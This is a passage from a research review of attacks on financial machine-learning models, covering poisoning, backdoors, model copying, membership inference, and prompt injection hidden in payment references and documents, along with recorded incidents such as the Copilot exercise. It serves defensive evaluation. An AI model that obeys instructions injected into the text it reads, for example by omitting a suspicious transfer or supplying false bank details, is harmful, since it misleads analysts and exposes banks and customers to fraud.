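The Elliptic data may also be a poor basis for testing attacks on links. *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (Maganti, 2026) compared models by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. A random forest that ignored the links scored 0.821, while the best graph network scored 0.689. In a separate test, randomly shuffling the links raised a graph network's F1 from 0.290 to 0.380, so an attack that rewired the links could raise the detector's score. But the shuffling test started from a much weaker network, so the result may not apply to the one that scored 0.689.

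Even the random forest's score may be too high, because some of the Elliptic features Maganti used contain information from the test period, which a detector in use would not have had. Šafář, Pluskal and colleagues (2026) discovered this in *The Enemy of Reproducibility is Opacity* by working out how Elliptic had calculated its undisclosed features.

Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen (2026), in *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics*, found a similar problem in an extension of the dataset with labels for Bitcoin addresses. They rebuilt the features using only information available at the time of each prediction, and separated the training and test addresses by date. The F1 of a random forest fell from 0.846 to 0.291, and it no longer did better than logistic regression. If an attack on the original version cut F1 from 0.85 to 0.60, that score could still be far above what the detector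 would achieve in use. Researchers should therefore correct the data before they measure the effect of an attack.

### Laundering that follows a template

Simulated bank data avoid missing labels, but the simulated criminals may behave too predictably. In *TransXion*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that many simulators insert laundering from a fixed set of templates. A detector can then score well by recognising the templates, which makes it look more robust than it is. Most of these datasets also lack customer profiles, so a model cannot tell that a payment is normal for a wholesaler but strange for a student.

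Chen and colleagues' own dataset has about 3 million transactions among 50,000 people and merchants with detailed profiles. To create varied laundering schemes, a program edits existing ones by adding intermediaries, merging or splitting accounts, and adjusting amounts or times. It favours edits that lower the risk score from an already trained monitor, while keeping the transactions plausible. The program then inserts each scheme among customers whose usual activity fits it.

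Detectors performed substantially worse on TransXion than on older simulated datasets. This result supports the researchers' argument but does not prove that the new data are realistic, because data can be hard for detectors for reasons unrelated to real laundering. The edits also target one monitor, so they may be less effective against a detector that works differently.

Templates could make the damage measured in the Delft results too high or too low. A model that has memorised a template may fail as soon as one link changes, while a model trained on more varied schemes might cope better. But real launderers can invent schemes unlike any in the IBM data, and adversarial training that only reroutes familiar schemes may not help against those. Repeating the attack on TransXion would help settle this.

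Östman and colleagues used AMLgentex to test a simpler change, in which simulated launderers switched to new patterns halfway through. Detection worsened as the new patterns appeared, improved for a while because they began like some of the old patterns, then worsened again. The launderers followed a schedule and did not learn from the detector, so a detector can lose performance even without an attack designed against it.

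Most of these tests also give the detector more transaction data than a real bank would have. HI-Small covers about 20,000 banks, and the Delft model uses transfers across all of them. A real bank usually can't see where money goes after it reaches another bank. A launderer could therefore hide part of a cycle by using accounts at other banks, without knowing anything about the model.

### Missing labels hide successful evasion

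To measure the effect of an attack, a tester has to know which transfers were illicit, but banks' laundering labels are mostly suspicions. The insurer Fremtind has the same problem, according to *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026), because court-confirmed cases are rare. *TRACK* (2026) also notes that models that score individual transfers rely on a label for each transfer, when the available label may cover a whole account.

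Labels are more likely to be missing for the launderers who are best at evasion. In the simulation used by *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), only 14.5% of criminal payments receive a confirmed label, and evasive schemes receive one about half as often as standard schemes. These rates are modelling choices rather than measurements from a bank, but they show how a test that relies on confirmed labels can under-represent evasive schemes.

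Suppose a bank handles 1,000 illicit transfers, half of them standard and half evasive. Its detector catches 80% of the standard ones and 20% of the evasive ones, so its true recall is 50%. Investigators eventually confirm 100 of the standard transfers and 50 of the evasive ones. If the detector caught the same shares of these, it flagged 80 standard and 10 evasive transfers, and the bank would calculate its recall as 90 out of 150, or 60%.

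The error can be much larger if investigators look only at transfers that the detector flags. Nobody would then investigate transfers that evade the detector through rerouting, and the bank would count the detector's failure to flag them as a correct decision.

Missing labels also weaken the defence. Heijmans and colleagues' adversarial training reroutes known illicit transfers among known criminal accounts. A bank could do this only for cases it had already found, and the same training would lead the model to treat undetected launderers as honest customers. In experiments by Östman and colleagues, detection worsened as labels became scarcer, and the two best graph models benefited most from having more labels. Graph models may therefore have a smaller advantage in a bank than they do on fully labelled data.

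A bank can partly avoid the problem by inserting test records into a copy of the system, because it knows their labels and can reroute some of them. The result would apply only to the kinds of scheme the bank's staff thought to insert.

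## Experiments on poisoned data, copied models, leaked records and injected instructions

Undetected fraud can also corrupt the next version of a detector, because the bank labels it as genuine and trains the new version on it. Researchers have tested this kind of poisoning on a real bank's transfers. There is much less evidence on copied models, leaked records and injected instructions, and a larger share of it comes from public data, simulation or calculation.

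### Fraud that enters the training data as genuine

Suppose a customer usually makes transfers of about €300, and a criminal with malware on the customer's computer sends €350 to the criminal's own account. If the detector doesn't flag the payment, it raises the customer's average, so a later transfer of €450 looks less unusual. This happens even without retraining, because the detector compares each payment with the customer's history. The next retraining also uses the €350 payment as an example of genuine behaviour.

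In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) simulated such an attack using about a million real transfers from an Italian bank. They added artificial frauds because the data contained too few real ones. Their attacker controlled the accounts of 30 customers for eight weeks and could choose the amount, time and number of transfers, but not the labels. Before sending a transfer, the attacker tried it on a substitute model and lowered the amount until the substitute accepted it. After each success, the attacker tried to steal more.

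To defend the detector, the researchers altered random genuine transfers in ways a careful thief might. They ran the altered transfers through the detector, labelled the ones it missed as fraud, and added those to the training data. The table shows the total stolen in thousands of euros, averaged over three attack strategies, with the detector retrained every two weeks.

| Detector | No knowledge, no defence | No knowledge, defence | Full knowledge, no defence | Full knowledge, defence |
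|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 187 | 1 | 424 | 102 |
| Random forest | 55 | 4 | 294 | 89 |
| Support vector machine | 291 | 25 | 920 | 247 |
| Logistic regression | 256 | 63 | 673 | 295 |
| Neural network | 267 | 114 | 502 | 326 |
| Active learning | 53 | 49 | 274 | 207 |

The support vector machine separates the two classes with a boundary, and the active-learning system selects cases for analysts to label. The defence worked very well for XGBoost and the random forest but barely helped the active-learning system.

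The defence also increased false alarms by 13% to 83%, depending on the model. A bank with 1,100 false alarms a day would then have about 1,250 to 2,000. The defence mainly stopped the first fraudulent transfer. Once one got through, the attacker could often keep increasing the amounts. In one test on the support vector machine, the defence cut total losses by 91%, but the weekly growth in the amount stolen rose from 105% to 204%.

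Two existing defences gave little protection. A filter for unusual training records did not help consistently because the frauds imitated the customers' normal behaviour. Adversarial training with FGSM, the single-step attack from image research, increased losses on the neural network by 13% when the attacker knew nothing about the network and reduced them by 4% when the attacker knew its features and retraining schedule.

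When the attacker lacked full knowledge, the injected frauds made up at most 0.024% of all transactions. That is far too few to change how the model treats most customers, but the attacker only needed the model to accept transfers from 30 accounts.

The losses come from evasion and poisoning together, so they do not show how much retraining added to them. Retraining weekly instead of every two weeks generally made little difference, but it nearly doubled losses on the neural network when the attacker had full knowledge.

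The simulation also assumes that customers never complain, because it lets only the detector stop an attack. When the attacker knew nothing about the detector, the largest loss was about €350,000, or nearly €12,000 per customer. Most people would notice that much money missing, and their complaints would correct the labels. Malware can hide the theft by altering the bank's web pages, but perhaps not for eight weeks, so the attack is more believable with small amounts.

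Ventura's master's thesis from the same university, *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, strengthened the attack and tested it on eight detectors. When the attacker had partial knowledge, the detection rate stayed between 0% and 50%, compared with more than 58% in every test of an earlier version. With full knowledge and a cautious strategy, the attacker stole between about €975,000 and more than €2.5 million from 15 customers through transfers within Italy. The higher figure is over €160,000 per customer, so the assumption about complaints matters even more.

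Ventura found that raising the amounts worked better than raising the number of transfers. A bank could therefore keep an older version of its detector and compare its scores with the new version's on the same new payments. If the new version is much more lenient towards large transfers from a few customers, the bank should call them before using their recent payments for training. This check would also need testing, because customers' spending changes for innocent reasons too.

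### Hidden triggers in loan and payment data

Backdoor poisoning is more deliberate. If a lender paid an outside company to train its credit model, someone there could alter the training data. The model would work normally in the lender's tests but approve anyone whose application contained a particular pattern of values, called the trigger.

Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, tested backdoor attacks on datasets that included a public one of 589,000 loans. In one version, they set three fields to their most common values, a combination that no unaltered record had. The attack succeeded almost every time on most models and datasets, including XGBoost on the loan data, with at most 3% of the records poisoned. Accuracy on unaltered records hardly changed. Even without an attack, the models classified only about 67% of loans correctly,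 so a few strange approvals would be hard to tell from normal mistakes.

Pleiter and colleagues chose the three fields that mattered most to the model, whether or not an applicant could set them. Their attacker could also change the labels. When they left the labels unchanged, the loan attack needed about twice as many poisoned records. An outsider without access to the data would have to create those records by taking out loans and repaying them. Even 0.1% of this dataset is nearly 600 loans, so an insider or a supplier is a more plausible attacker.

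The best of their defences was Spectral Signatures, which looks for training records that produce unusual activity inside a neural network. It separated most poisoned records from clean ones, but it mostly failed when the attacker chose trigger values common among records of the target class. It also relies on the internal layers of a neural network, which gradient-boosted trees do not have.

A lender could search the data for the trigger by checking every set of three fields. This dataset has 68 fields, which gives about 50,000 sets, and a computer can check them easily. A combination of values that suddenly appears in hundreds of loans, all with the same outcome, would deserve investigation. This method would miss triggers that alter each record differently.

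*CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) uses such a trigger. It shifts every record by the same amounts, so the resulting values depend on the original record. In the paper's tests on the 2013 card payments, with 1% of the records poisoned, XGBoost classified 99.87% of payments with the trigger as genuine.

That figure is weak evidence that the trigger could hide fraud. Genuine payments make up 99.83% of the dataset, so a model that ignored the trigger and approved every payment would score about the same if the test included genuine payments. It probably did, because the dataset's 492 frauds are too few to give a rate of 99.87% in a single run.

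The opposite attack, which makes payments look fraudulent, succeeded 99.93% of the time. But 1% of this dataset is about 2,850 records, and labelling that many as fraud would multiply the number of recorded frauds by almost seven, which any bank would notice.

The results on a public bank-marketing dataset are more convincing because its two classes are nearly equal in size. With 1% of the records poisoned, the attack succeeded 94% to 95% of the time on XGBoost, even though the attacker had designed the trigger on a different model. Across all the datasets, two methods for detecting backdoors found none of the attacks. A third, Spectral Signatures, missed more than 78% even in the settings least favourable to the attacker, and removing parts of the neural network failed in more than 75% of tests.

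These attacks assume access to the training set, so restricting who can change it remains the most reliable protection. Such restrictions help less when a supplier sends the bank a finished model. According to *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (2026), a modelling paper, a poisoned update can pass the supplier's own release checks and be difficult for customers to detect. If the update makes a money-laundering monitor rank its alerts badly, the bank sees no immediate loss. The bank could test every update on a set of past cases that it never shares with the supplier. This would reveal a general decline in performance, but probably not a backdoor whose trigger is absent from those cases.

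### Poisoned updates when banks train together

Money often moves through several banks, but privacy law and competition discourage them from sharing customer records. Federated learning can partly solve this problem. Each bank trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes in the model's parameters to a coordinator, which averages them and sends back the result. *The Role of Federated Learning in Improving Financial Security* (2025) describes how this could help banks detect laundering patterns that none of them sees in full.

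One dishonest or hacked participant can affect everyone's model. Pleiter and colleagues describe an earlier attack, tested on loan data, that divides a trigger among several participants. Tajalli and colleagues note that the attack sets six fields above their highest normal values, so a range check on each bank's own records could catch it. But the coordinator can't run that check because it never sees the records.

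Nayak (2024), in *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation*, simulated a cruder attack on 20 institutions. Five of them reversed their updates and doubled them before sending. If every honest institution wanted to raise a parameter by 1, the average would be

$$\frac{15\times 1+5\times(-2)}{20}=0.25,$$

so the attackers would cancel three quarters of the progress. The defence, a trimmed mean, sorts the 20 values for each parameter and discards the six highest and six lowest before averaging. In this simple case, it removes all five hostile values. Real institutions have different customers and send different updates, so trimming also discards honest information.

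Nayak also added random noise to each update to provide differential privacy. The table gives accuracy and F1 (which combines precision and recall) on the rarer class.

| Setting | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, ordinary average | 84.1% | 0.722 |
| Attack, ordinary average | 67.7% | 0.030 |
| Attack, noise only | 66.3% | 0.024 |
| Attack, trimmed mean | 76.7% | 0.393 |
| Attack, trimmed mean and noise | 65.1% | 0.119 |

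The trimmed mean recovered about half of the lost F1, but adding noise removed most of that gain. Noise makes honest updates differ more from one another, so hostile ones stand out less. About 30% of the records belonged to the rarer class, so a model that never predicted it would be about 70% accurate, which is higher than the accuracy with the combined defence.

The experiment shows that the two defences can interfere with each other, but the size of the effect could be very different at a bank. The 12,000 records were artificial and had no financial meaning, and one class made up 30% of them, which makes it far more common than fraud.

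Anti-money-laundering research offers more realistic data than Nayak's artificial records. *Pricing Cross-Bank Context in Federated Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) trains graph models on the IBM laundering simulation, with its banks divided into 4 to 32 groups, and compares ways for honest groups to share information. The researchers could run a much better test than Nayak's by adding one group that sends poisoned updates and measuring how much laundering the other groups then miss.

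### Copying a credit model from its answers

How much a loan applicant can learn about a credit model depends on what the lender shows them. A logistic regression with $d$ inputs calculates the probability of default $p$ from

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=b+\sum_{i=1}^{d}w_i x_i.$$

If a lender revealed $p$ exactly, each application would give one equation for the unknown weights. If ten inputs could vary and the others stayed fixed, eleven suitable applications would be enough to calculate the ten weights and the constant. An exact interest rate could reveal almost as much if it depended only on $p$.

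A plain approval or refusal reveals much less. An attacker would have to find points where the decision changes, for example by repeatedly halving a range of stated incomes. Narrowing a €40,000 range to within €100 takes about nine applications, so locating the decision boundary with ten such points would take about 90. These counts are calculated for an ideal model that never changes. Copying a tree-based model usually takes more queries because its boundary has many steps.

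Reasons for refusal shorten the search for a credit model's weights. One common way to choose the reasons is to calculate $w_i(x_i-\bar{x}_i)$ for each input, where $w_i$ is the weight, $x_i$ is the applicant's value and $\bar{x}_i$ is a reference value such as the average, and report the inputs that raised the risk most. If a lender lists high debt ahead of short employment, the applicant learns that debt raised the risk more. Over many applications, these rankings narrow down the possible weights. A lender that must explain refusals cannot withhold the reasons, but it can leave out exact scores and contributions.

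Showing a few price bands instead of an exact rate also helps, although an attacker can still look for the edges of the bands. A limit of three applications per person would force an attacker to use at least 30 identities to make the 90 queries. A dishonest broker with real clients could easily get around that limit, so the lender would need to compare applications across people and look for groups that differ only in one or two fields. Honest applicants also try different loan amounts, and comparison websites send many requests, so a strict limit would turn away legitimate business.

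Query limits do not stop an attacker who can train a substitute model on other data. In Paladini and colleagues' experiments, the attacker trained one on older transfers from the same bank, without seeing any of the target's outputs. The substitute rejected about nine in ten proposed frauds, and the real detectors accepted 49% to 83% of the frauds it passed. Knowing the target's features and retraining schedule brought no consistent advantage. These figures probably overstate the attacker's success, because few criminals have hundreds of thousands of a bank's past transfers. But they suggest that a leaked data file could be more useful to an attacker than months of queries.

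These results concern payment fraud and don't measure how well query limits or price bands protect a credit model, but a lender can measure this on its own system. Testers could collect a fixed number of answers through the public application form, train a substitute model on them, and count how many altered applications that pass the substitute also pass the real model. Overall agreement between the two models would be a poor measure, because if the real model approves 80% of applicants, a substitute that approves everyone agrees with it 80% of the time.

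### Leaked records and the cost of noise

Models often give more confident answers on records from their training data than on new ones. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a person's record submits it and treats unusually high confidence as a sign that the model was trained on it. To attack a credit model, an outsider would need the person's credit bureau data as well as the application, and most lenders would return only a decision. An employee, a supplier or a partner in joint training is much better placed because they may see exact scores or the model itself.

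A successful test can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. If an attacker has the records of 10,000 people, 1,000 of whom were in the training data, a test that flags 5% of those 1,000 and 1% of the other 9,000 flags 50 people correctly and 90 wrongly. A lender should therefore ask testers what share of the people in the training data they can find at a very low false alarm rate, since an average over everyone can hide a small group whose records leak badly.

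Differential privacy limits this share. If $F$ is the attacker's false alarm rate and $T$ is the share of members found, then

$$T\le e^{\varepsilon}F+\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a small allowance for failures of the guarantee. With $\varepsilon=1$ and a false alarm rate of 1%, the attacker can find at most about 2.7% of members. With $\varepsilon=9.3$, the bound exceeds 100% even at a false alarm rate of one in 10,000, so it guarantees nothing useful at that rate.

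The usual training method limits how much each record can change the model in one step, then adds random noise. This is likely to make rare kinds of fraud especially hard to learn. If 20 records show a new scam and each can contribute at most $C$, their combined effect is at most $20C$. A pattern in 2,000 genuine payments can have an effect of up to $2{,}000C$, while the noise is the same for both. The model may therefore learn ordinary behaviour well but miss the scam, with little change in overall accuracy.

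In Nayak's simulation, adding privacy noise to the trimmed mean during the attack on joint training reduced F1 from 0.393 to 0.119, a loss of about 70%. The experiment did not test noise without an attack, so it cannot show how much the noise would lower F1 for a group of honest banks. Nayak also did not run a membership inference attack, so the experiment does not measure how much privacy the noise adds.

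The privacy guarantee is also weaker than it first appears. Nayak's approximate formula gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 9.3 for the main settings, but it assumes that each institution has a one in 20 chance of taking part in a round. The algorithm uses all 20 institutions in every round, and without that assumption the formula gives about 186. Nayak recommends a more exact calculation for real use, and a bank should insist on one before accepting such a large drop in detection.

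The noise added for differential privacy protects records from people who see the model or its outputs, but not from someone who copies the training file. For a fraud detector that returns only approvals and refusals, a bank may get more protection from restricting access to exact scores and deleting old training files. Differential privacy is more useful when the bank shares a model with competitors, because it can no longer control how they probe it.

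### Instructions hidden in payments and documents

Language models create a different problem because they read text that outsiders write. The sender of a payment chooses its reference, an applicant supplies bank statements, and a customer under investigation may send a letter that ends up in the alert file. If a model summarises these for an analyst, an instruction in any of them could make it leave out a suspicious transfer or recommend closing the case.

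*When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, describes several ways to hide injected instructions. Attackers can insert zero-width characters, which a person cannot see, or replace letters with similar ones from another alphabet. A filter that searches for forbidden phrases may then miss an instruction that the model can still interpret. A bank can remove invisible characters and convert similar letters to a standard form before the model reads the text. This is easy to do, but it does not help against an instruction written in ordinary words.

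*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) tests customer-service agents against a closely related attack, in which an attacker messages the agent to try to get money or other benefits. It covers ten service domains and five types of injection, and judges each agent on its first reply. The scenarios are artificial, and the attacker writes to the agent directly, whereas hidden text in a bank statement reaches the model through a document that an employee asked it to read. A low attack success rate on this benchmark would therefore not show that a model is safe when it reads documents.

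A test of single replies can also understate the risk from customers who keep trying. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 64%. A bank evaluating a defence should therefore let testers try repeatedly and change their wording after each failure.

To test a model that reads alerts, testers could take several hundred closed cases with known outcomes, add hidden instructions to some of the documents, and count how often the model's recommendation changes. They should repeat the test with the defence switched on. They should also check the model's summaries of unaltered cases, because a defence that deletes half of every document would block many injections but force analysts to read the originals themselves.

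Besides restricting the model's permissions, a bank can limit the damage from a successful injection by having ordinary software calculate the transfer totals and show them beside the summary. The totals will then include a large payment even if the summary omits it. The bank should also keep the model's recommendations out of the training labels until an analyst has checked the source documents. Otherwise, an instruction hidden in one payment could lead the next monitor to treat similar payments as harmless.

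## Criminal behaviour, recorded incidents and practitioner surveys

Criminals' attacks on financial models are harder to study than researchers' experiments, because criminals rarely publish their methods and a payment that evades a detector looks like any other payment. Some evidence comes from banks' transaction records, where certain kinds of evasion should leave a statistical trace.

### Testing whether launderers know a bank's thresholds

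Many money-laundering monitors raise an alert when a transaction reaches an amount that the bank keeps secret. A launderer who learned the amount could split larger sums into payments just below it, a practice called smurfing. Bank employees sometimes help launderers, so the secret amount can leak. Congress outlawed smurfing in 1986 to protect the publicly known \$10,000 reporting threshold.

Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2025), in *Searching for Smurfs*, looked for signs of a leak at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients. If launderers know a threshold, there should be unusually many transactions just below it and unusually few just above it. The test has four steps:

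1. Sort the transactions into bands by size, on a logarithmic scale, with the threshold at the edge of a band.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the bands away from the threshold, and use it to predict the bands near it.
3. Add the surplus below the threshold to the shortfall above it.
4. Repeat the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the data to see whether chance could explain the total.

As a formula, the total is

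$$\zeta=\sum_{\text{below}}(n_i-\hat n_i)+\sum_{\text{above}}(\hat n_i-n_i),$$

where $n_i$ is the share of transactions in band $i$ and $\hat n_i$ is the predicted share. If the band below the threshold holds 8.6% of transactions instead of a predicted 8.0%, and the band above holds 5.7% instead of 6.0%, then $\zeta$ is 0.9%. The researchers treat this as a sign of smurfing only if about 95% of the resamples also give a total above zero.

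Jensen and colleagues first tried the test on simulated data in which they had split a known share of transactions. They then applied it to two types of real transaction from 2019, which they call A and B to keep the bank's rules secret. The table gives the range of $\zeta$, in percent, for different choices of how far above the threshold to look.

| Data | Type A, about 50,000 transactions | Type B, about 250,000 transactions |
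|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no smurfing | −0.46 to −0.06 | −0.05 to −0.02 |
| Simulated, 0.1% of transactions split | −0.15 to 0.19, not detected | 0.26 to 0.30, detected in two of three versions |
| Simulated, 0.5% of transactions split | 1.05 to 1.20, detected | 1.25 to 1.88, detected |
| Real | −3.22 to −0.97, no sign | −0.46 to 0.12, no sign |

The result for type B is fairly reassuring, because smurfing in 0.5% of transactions would probably have shown up. The result for type A is less clear. Its real totals are far below the simulated totals without smurfing, so the curve evidently fits the real data less well. Splitting 0.5% of transactions raised the simulated total by only about 1.3 to 1.5 points, so the same amount of smurfing in the real data could have left the total below zero.

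Small gangs could also escape the test. In the simulation, 0.1% of type A meant 49 large transactions split into 106 smaller ones, and no version of the test detected them. The test also assumes that launderers keep their payments just below the threshold, because every extra payment adds cost and risk. Judging by the spread of the data, the band below the threshold extends down to roughly half of it. A launderer who kept every payment under half the threshold would create no surplus in that band.

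The bank later dropped the type A threshold, so the researchers also compared a month of transactions from before the change with the same period a year later. They found no significant difference ($p=0.26$). This check adds little to the main test because, at the 2019 volume, a month has only about 4,200 type A transactions, and the two distributions would have to differ by about 3 percentage points for the result to be significant.

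This evidence covers only one bank's fixed thresholds and one way to launder money, smurfing. Jensen and colleagues accept that the result cannot prove the bank's monitoring works. A bank could adapt the method to a learned model by looking for a surplus of payments that score just below the cut-off. Model scores may not follow a smooth curve, so the bank would first have to insert test records to learn how much evasion the method could detect.

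### Recorded attacks on identity checks and other systems

Public catalogues describe a few financial cases in which criminals misled a model. The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI, labels each case as an incident or an exercise, which matters because many well-known cases are demonstrations. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) re-examines cases mainly from ATLAS and finds several reasons why supposedly real attacks may pose little risk. For example, in some cases academics attacked a working system without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to attack it.

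The clearest criminal case involved a Shanghai tax office. Two people bought stolen identity details and face photographs, used software to turn the photographs into videos with blinking eyes, and fed the videos to the face-recognition service through a virtual camera. The service accepted the videos, so the attack counts as a successful evasion. The pair then issued false invoices through a shell company.

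It is unclear how much the pair stole. MITRE says they collected \$77 million, but the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* gives \$76.2 million as the value of the invoices, which may be much more than the pair earned. Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* reports that the authorities prosecuted both.

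A case at the identity-checking service ID.me looks similar, but the failure was in the wider process, which accepted forged driving licences, and not in the face comparison. From October 2020 to December 2021, a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California and received at least \$3.4 million. He put photographs of himself in wigs on forged licences that carried other people's details, then wore the same wig for the selfie. The face comparison correctly matched the two pictures, so a face-recognition model that resisted every altered image would not have stopped him.

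The evidence about ProKYC, a tool for opening accounts under false identities, is weaker, and the tool's sale is better documented than any particular theft. ProKYC generates identity documents and matching selfie videos to defeat cryptocurrency exchanges' checks on new customers. The security company Cato Networks found it on sale to criminals in 2024. MITRE records this as an incident but gives the target only as "KYC [know your customer] verification services". The AI Incident Database's *Report 4181* (2024) links to an incident whose title includes "allegedly", while the OECD's *Deepfake Tool ProKYC Exploited for Crypto Exchange Fraud* (2024) treats the financial harm as established. The OECD marks its summary as AI-generated, so "allegedly" seems the safer wording.

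The table adds two exercises with a financial purpose and one attack on a phishing detector.

| Case | Crime or exercise | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai tax office | Crime | The face-recognition model accepted animated photographs |
| ID.me | Crime | The process accepted forged licences; the face comparison was correct |
| ProKYC | Crime, with few details of victims | Face and document checks, if the tool works as its sellers advertise |
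| Mobile identity check | Exercise by iProov | The face check accepted a swapped face |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Exercise by Zenity | The language model gave false bank details, which could deceive an employee |
| Phishing detector | Crime | One image model missed altered logos, but other parts of the system caught the sites |

iProov (2025) publicised its exercise as a contribution to ATLAS. The company sells identity checks, so it has a commercial interest in the threat, and SecurityBrief reports that the bypass took place in a test environment. The Copilot exercise used prompt injection. Researchers sent an email containing false payment details and hidden instructions, so that an employee who asked the assistant for a supplier's bank account would receive the attacker's instead.

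None of the cases in the table is a confirmed attack on a model that scores payments for fraud, accounts for money laundering or borrowers for default. But criminals who defeat an identity check can still harm the firms that use these models. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) lists illicit loan applications among the uses of face-swapping. If a thief passes the identity check under a stolen name, the lender may lose its money even though the credit model scored the victim's good record correctly.

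### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) describe the attack on the phishing detector in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They argue that real attackers use simple tactics, so security teams have reason to give low priority to the sophisticated attacks in research papers. They searched the AI Incident Database and found no evidence of a real incident involving adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

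Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company's working phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a few of the rest and found tricks that had been known for decades.

This sample cannot show that nobody uses gradients, because it contains only pages that the detector was unsure about. A well-designed attack could make the detector classify a phishing page as genuine with high confidence, so the page would never reach the experts. The researchers concede this limit in their slides: "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same claim about attacks on network security, but cites Apruzzese and colleagues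 for it and reports no new search.

Their economic argument is stronger. An attacker will choose the cheapest method that works, and ordinary fraud often works. The example detector at the start of this report caught 71% of frauds, so a thief who ignored it and tried each card once would need an average of 3.4 cards per success. A method that raised the success rate to 50% would reduce this to two. Saving 1.4 cards per success might not justify hiring someone who can build a substitute model.

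The structure of real systems also makes elaborate attacks harder. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers that each combine machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks that rely on many queries, and the final response takes time, so an attacker cannot easily tell which change worked. Card issuers have a similar advantage when an investigator blocks a card the day after a payment is approved.

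Attackers can search for a model's weaknesses without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes, keeps the best one and repeats. Lunghi and colleagues suggest a similar method for card fraud, in which a gang sacrifices some stolen cards to learn what the bank accepts. They expect it to work against detectors that are not state of the art, but do not document a gang using it. FRAUD-RLA, an attack that learned only from approvals and refusals, got 97% of simulated payments past a neural network.

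Criminals can also buy expertise. Buyers of a tool like ProKYC do not need to understand face recognition, because the developer has done the difficult work for all of them. A tool for evading fraud detectors could spread in the same way, although every bank's model is different and the developer would need to keep updating the tool. The simple tactics that Apruzzese and colleagues observed are therefore better evidence of present attacks than of what criminals could do if a better method became cheap.

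The dispute affects which test a bank should run first. A white-box gradient attack is still useful for finding weaknesses, but a random search with a limited number of attempts is closer to what a fraudster could do. If the random search succeeds, the bank is vulnerable even if no criminal can compute a gradient.

### How AI agents could change the cost

Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 competition in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their own knowledge of phishing, so the winners may have saved queries by taking more time. An AI agent could reduce the labour that such an attack requires.

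An agent that did this work cheaply would make the patient approach more attractive. In card fraud, where each query can use up a card, it could study a few refusals and choose the next payment carefully. It would not make the cards cheaper or give a launderer feedback that the bank never provides. The savings are likely to be largest where queries cost almost nothing, as with an online loan form that gives instant quotes without verifying identity.

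Some attackers can already spread queries over many accounts. MITRE records a February 2026 report by Anthropic that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to copy abilities of its Claude models. That is an average of about 670 queries per account.

Those attackers were companies, and their target answers almost any customer's questions in full. A fraudster would need thousands of plausible identities to do the same to a lender. The case therefore supports monitoring for patterns across accounts, but it does not show how much an agent would save a criminal.

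Attackers are also experimenting with prompt injection. In 2025, Check Point Research found a malware prototype containing instructions for language models to report no malware. The instructions did not work on the models the researchers tested. A bank that uses a language model to review alerts should still expect somebody to put similar instructions in a payment reference.

### What practitioners report

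Surveys can reveal attacks that never reach a public catalogue, but only if they include questions about them. Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, found that 25 of 28 organisations lacked the tools to protect their models. The finding is useful as history, but it is now six years old and comes from a small sample. It also concerns readiness, so it does not show how many of the organisations had been attacked.

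*Towards more Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (2024), a presentation of work by Grosse and colleagues, reports a later survey of 271 people who worked with AI, recruited in 2023. The researchers asked about conditions that make attacks possible, including who could access models and data and where the data came from, and compared the answers with what academic papers assume about attackers. They describe the sample as representative of AI engineers, who may know little about how criminals target banks.

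Based on this comparison, a fraud team may find it useful to list everyone outside the bank who can submit inputs to each model or see its outputs.

An earlier survey led by Grosse helped prompt the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues. A research seminar in July 2022 opened with the survey's results, and several people from industry remarked there that "real attackers guess". Practitioners apparently did not regard the attacks in academic papers as a serious problem. Their opinion deserves some weight because they see real attacks, but they can only judge from the ones they notice.

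The US Treasury's 42 interviews are closer to finance, and they led to a list of threats that includes poisoning, evasion and model extraction. The list shows which attacks the sector takes seriously. To learn how often they happen, researchers would need to ask each bank how many times in the past year it had confirmed that someone was testing what its model would accept. They should also ask how the bank looks for such testing, because a bank that never looks would report no cases even if some had occurred.

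### What silence can mean

No attack on a fraud, money-laundering or credit model has been publicly confirmed, and such attacks may be rare. This is plausible while ordinary fraud remains profitable, and the smurfing study offers modest support for it, though only for one kind of evasion at one bank. But attacks could also be common and go undetected, since a bank cannot identify them from its losses.

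Banks may also detect attacks without reporting them publicly, because details of a weakness could help other criminals. Jensen and colleagues would not even disclose which kinds of transaction they had studied. Banks can share what they know through MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which names Citigroup, JPMorganChase, Lloyds, National Australia Bank and Standard Chartered among the contributors to a project that strengthened ATLAS.

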